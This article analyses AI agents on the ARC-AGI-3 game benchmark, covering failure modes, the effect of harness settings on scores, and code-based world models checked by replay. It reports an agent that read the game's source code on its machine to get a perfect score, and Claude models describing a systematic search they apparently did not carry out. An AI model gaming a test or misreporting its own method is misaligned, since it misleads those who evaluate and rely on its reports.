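In March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI systems, announced ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and a set of legal actions at each step, but no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal. Each game has several levels, and a later level may depend on something the agent could ignore in the first.

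The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the median for the people who completed that level. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the median. Twenty-five of the games are public and serve as an easier demonstration set, while ARC Prize keeps others private for its official tests.

### Imagined rules and a progress bar

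In May 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 replays that included the models' reasoning. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. For each public game, the foundation wrote down a correct strategy, had coding agents compare the model's reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

In the most common failure, models noticed what an action did but didn't work out a general rule. In one game, Opus had identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured paint, but it never combined the two actions to reproduce the target picture. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Pong or Sokoban. They sometimes completed a level without working out why they had succeeded, then applied the wrong theory to the next level.

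In several cases, models invented structures that were not in the game. In the game labelled cn04, Opus found the right method at step 23: rotate a shape, then place it. By step 60 it was pursuing what ARC Prize calls "fake top-row progress," apparently because it had mistaken something in the top row of the screen for a progress bar. In ar25, Opus discovered that it could move the axis of a mirror, but then adopted rules about punching holes and needing a flip, which the game does not have. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in *Theory of Space*, where models overwrote correct map entries with wrong ones.

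GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20, which is about key combinations, for the ball-and-paddle game Breakout. A player who expects Breakout will probably look for a ball and a paddle among objects that are neither.

In the game ka59, Opus wrongly believed that a click teleported the active character. It completed the first level in 37 actions anyway because the level was forgiving, so someone who saw only that level would have had no reason to doubt the belief. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus then decided that clicking on a target would fill it, and it never recovered.

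These replays show that such errors occur and what they look like, but not how often they occur. ARC Prize gives no counts for the three patterns, even the one it calls dominant. The replays don't prove that the false theories caused the low scores, because nobody corrected a theory to see whether the model then did better. The coding agents also knew the right strategy when they looked for faults, as did the model that labelled the failed attempts in *TopoBench*.

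The comparison between the two models is weaker still. ARC Prize concludes that Opus settles too quickly on a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 has trouble settling on any. But GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs designed to make the model describe more explicitly what it thought was happening. Having to keep explaining the game may well lead a model to produce more theories.

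### Reasoning that the test setup deleted

In July 2026, OpenAI blamed much of the confusion on the test setup. Its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

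OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

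François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to setups built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use if testers report the settings and the cost.

The dispute matters to anyone who judges a model by its notes. For example, an agent might decide while reasoning that X stands for a switch, but write only "X at (12,4), use last" in its notes. The setup then deletes the reasoning. On the next turn, the agent reads the note, guesses that X is the exit and plans a route to it. The notes now contain a symbol conflict, although the agent could no longer see its definition of X.

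A fair record check would therefore compare each note with the input the model still had when it wrote the note. By that standard, a note that contradicts the current screen is the model's error, and the model could have avoided the conflict over X by writing a clearer note. But if the notes contradict a plan that the setup has deleted, the fault lies in the combined system of model and software.

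Deleted reasoning might explain why Opus 4.7 gave up the right method in cn04 after step 23. But it is unclear how far OpenAI's complaint applies to Anthropic's model. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered.

### GPT-6 Astra's notation

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model both ways and published the results in September 2026, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The alternative, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. These are the scores on the semi-private games, in percent:

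| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's figure comes from the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the standard setup. In the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%.

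The bottom row of the table complicates OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning switched off, there should be little or no reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised the score by more than 61 points. Much of that gain probably came from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation.

Newer models show the same gap between scores with an adapter and scores in the standard setup. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), it did so with an adapter and scored 70.3% in the standard setup. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%. The gaps suggest that even current models leave useful information out of their notes, although the setups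 also differ in other ways.

Astra's notes are nevertheless far more precise than the vague summaries Wong and colleagues saw from small models. ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as a shorthand the model made up as it played. The first three examples below come from the game s5i5, in which the player adjusts coloured mechanisms, and the last comes from wa30.

| Astra's note | What it records |
|---|---|
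| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | The level, the rotation of a hub and the lengths of mechanisms |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | A plan for the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10, in order |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Where to click for each operation |
| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | The turn, and the player's position, load and direction |

ARC Prize reports no test of whether these symbols kept their meaning, and even the published examples use some of them in two ways. In the first note, 8 is both the level number and a mechanism's colour. The equals sign gives a length in "14=1" and the position of a control in "14+=(59,11)", which Astra wrote 16 frames later. A strict check for internal consistency would flag both as conflicts, although the context makes the meaning fairly clear. A proper test would collect every note from a run, establish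 what each symbol refers to and compare it with the recorded frames.

Astra's results suggest that its notes were not badly misleading. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. However, it could also draw on its hidden reasoning in that setup, so this does not prove that the notes were accurate or that Astra relied on them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing advocate of symbolic world models, was impressed by the notation but considers its robustness the key open question (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

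### World models written as code

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could run its own programs. In tu93, a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened.

A program of this kind is a map that the agent writes and can run. It calculates the next state from a state and an action, so the agent can try out plans without using up moves in the real game. Zeng and colleagues divide writing one into two parts, in which the agent first has to decide which patches of colour are objects and which of their properties matter, and then find the rules by which they change. Earlier systems could skip the first part because someone gave them the symbols. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) argue that such systems are not enough when the right symbols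 and the goal are unknown and keep changing.

Code makes a strict record check possible. In a system by Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, the check works as follows:

1. The program reconstructs the starting state of a recorded attempt and draws it as a 64-by-64 grid, which must match the recorded grid exactly.
2. The checker feeds in the recorded actions one at a time, and the program calculates each new state.
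3. After each action, every square must match the record, as must the game's status, such as whether the player has lost.

Any mismatch identifies an action whose effect the program got wrong. The agent can override visual details that it can't explain, but this triggers a warning.

Counting correct squares would give a misleadingly high score to a program that always predicts no change, much as it does to a blank map. When a one-square piece moves by one square, the program still gets 99.95% of the grid right. *ScratchWorld* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) criticises tests of world models for rewarding this kind of copying. Under exact replay, the program fails at the first move.

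Exact replay tests how things behave and look, but not what the agent calls them. A program that labels a key "ball" throughout will pass as long as the key moves correctly. The wrong name may be harmless in the program, but it could mislead the agent when it guesses what to do with the object.

### Text notes compared with checked programs

Rodionov tested how much these programs help by comparing four versions of one coding agent on the 25 public games, in June and July 2026. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated it. The third received regular prompts to simplify its program, for example by replacing special cases with general rules. The fourth received the same prompts, along with templates, checking tools and instructions to make its program pass exact replay. These are the scores, in percent:

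| Model and reasoning effort | Text notes | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replay-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with replay checks scored highest in every row, 2 to 13 points above text notes. But a program without checks did no better than notes overall, and it did worse with GPT-5.5. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the simulator took effort away from playing the game.

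Part of the lead may come from the templates and other tools that only the fourth version received, so Rodionov does not attribute the lead to replay alone. The full package scored between 0.6 and 8.6 points higher than the simplified program. It also used roughly two to three times as many tokens as text notes, after weighting by price.

Each version played each game only once, which leaves a lot to chance. In one game, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 91% with text notes and 5% with the replay-checked program, apparently because the model got stuck on a wrong idea. That game alone shifts the 25-game average by 3.4 points, more than the 2.3-point difference between the two versions' averages for this model and effort level.

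In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay-checked version scored 99.0% at extra-high effort and the version with text notes scored 92.3%. At maximum effort, the scores were 98.8% and 96.0%, and both versions completed every level. Stronger models therefore seem to need the checks less, at least on these games. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so their training data may have included the games.

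Even the text notes were part of a generous setup, in which all four versions could write files and run code, and normally kept one continuous conversation throughout a game. GPT-5.5 scored between 51% and 75% in this setup, compared with 0.43% in the official test. The public games are easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the two sets of games differed by less than a factor of two when the setup was the same. Most of GPT-5.5's improvement must therefore have another cause, most likely the setup. This is another reason not to treat its confused official runs as a measure of the model alone.

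Agents do not need code to get a perfect score on the public games. VISTA, a system that Wu (2026) discusses for comparison in *Kepler*, reached 100% with Claude Opus 5. It looked at pictures of the game, reasoned in ordinary language and kept every past frame in memory. The main system Wu describes also reached 100% with Opus 5, by writing programs and checking them against the record.

### Programs that fit the record and are still wrong

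A program can reproduce everything an agent has seen and still be wrong about moves it hasn't tried. Suppose an agent has pressed "right" twice in a game with five squares:

```
start            P . . . .
after "right"    . P . . .
after "right"    . . P . .
```

Two programs can both fit the agent's record perfectly but differ in what happens at the edge, which the agent has never reached. In one, the player stops at the right edge, while in the other it comes back on the left. If the next level requires the player to go off one side and return on the other, an agent with the first program will find no solution, however long it searches.

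Wu's agent had much the same problem in the game sp80. Its program reproduced 4,655 of 4,670 recorded steps (99.7%), and in its notes the agent attributed the 15 mismatches to how the game signals that it is over. The agent then reported searching about 410 million configurations for a solution to the last level without finding one. It was missing a rule about how falling material is deflected, which was visible in the animation but not in the still frames it had been using. After Wu supplied the animation frames, the agent found the rule and completed the level in 57 actions.

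The agent may not have needed the animation, because the number of frames in each step already contained clues, and Wu did not run a comparable new attempt without it. Still, the agent had little reason to doubt its program after a nearly perfect replay. Rodionov's checker also compares only still frames, so a program could pass without accounting for anything that happened between them.

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) measured the damage from a missing rule in a controlled experiment. Language models from the GPT-5.4 family wrote programs for a small war game, and a planning algorithm used them to choose moves. Aguilar Martín omitted a tiebreak rule from the instructions. This rule decided about 2.5% of games between random players but roughly half of the games between competent ones.

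Programs without the rule could pass the check with 100% accuracy if no game in the random sample triggered the rule. They were also correct on more than 98% of the positions the planner considered. But an agent built to play just like such a program won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the full rules.

The expected harm depends on how likely the check is to miss the rule:

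```
danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N
```

Missing the rule lowers the win rate by 9.1 percentage points here. If 2.5% of random games trigger the rule, a check of 20 random games misses it 60% of the time (0.975^20), so the expected loss is about 5.5 points. A check of 200 games misses it less than 1% of the time, but 82% of the time it would miss a rule that comes up once in a thousand random games.

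The formula assumes random, independent games, but an agent in ARC-AGI-3 chooses its own actions and may avoid whole parts of a game. It also assumes that a model will add the rule once the check reveals it. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the models wrote rules into code when the instructions stated them, but did not infer the missing rule from examples, no matter how many they received. Agents in ARC-AGI-3 evidently infer rules from what they see, so that finding does not apply everywhere.

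Choosing better test cases can help more than adding more of them. In a second game, a deliberately faulty program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the random games with a game played by a competent player, the checks found four mismatches.

An agent can predict a game accurately without having built a model of it. In one of Wu's early runs, an agent found the game's source code on the computer and read all 2,172 lines. It scored 100% with no wrong predictions, compared with 47% in a clean run.

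### A search that Claude only narrated

An agent can also misdescribe its own method. *Can AI solve a maze?*, an undated blog post by fffej, describes an informal test of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, without giving version numbers. The model could move or look around in a maze of about ten squares by ten. At each square it was told only which exits were open and whether it had reached the goal.

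When prompted for a representation of the maze, Haiku wrote that it was carrying out a depth-first search, which means following one path to its end, then returning to the last junction with an untried exit. But according to fffej, Haiku kept going round the same paths. Sonnet started well but stopped using its map within a few moves.

Retracing steps does not by itself contradict the claim, because a depth-first search has to return from every dead end. But in a maze without loops, it never uses the same passage more than twice. Counting the passes in the move record could settle the question, but fffej judged by watching. Taking a hundred moves does not contradict the claim either, since a complete search of 100 squares without loops can take up to 198.

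Opus did reach the exit when the prompt asked for a representation, and then wrote that its systematic search had let it map the whole maze. The map it drew is inconsistent, because the square (3,−7) appears in two places. It also seems to conflict with the route written underneath. That route enters the stretch from (2,0) to (5,0), which the map marks as leading to dead ends. After a gap, the route's last twelve steps fit a path from (6,0), just beyond that stretch, to the exit at (9,−9), so the error is probably in the map. Opus drew the map only after finding the exit, so these mistakes could not have affected its moves.
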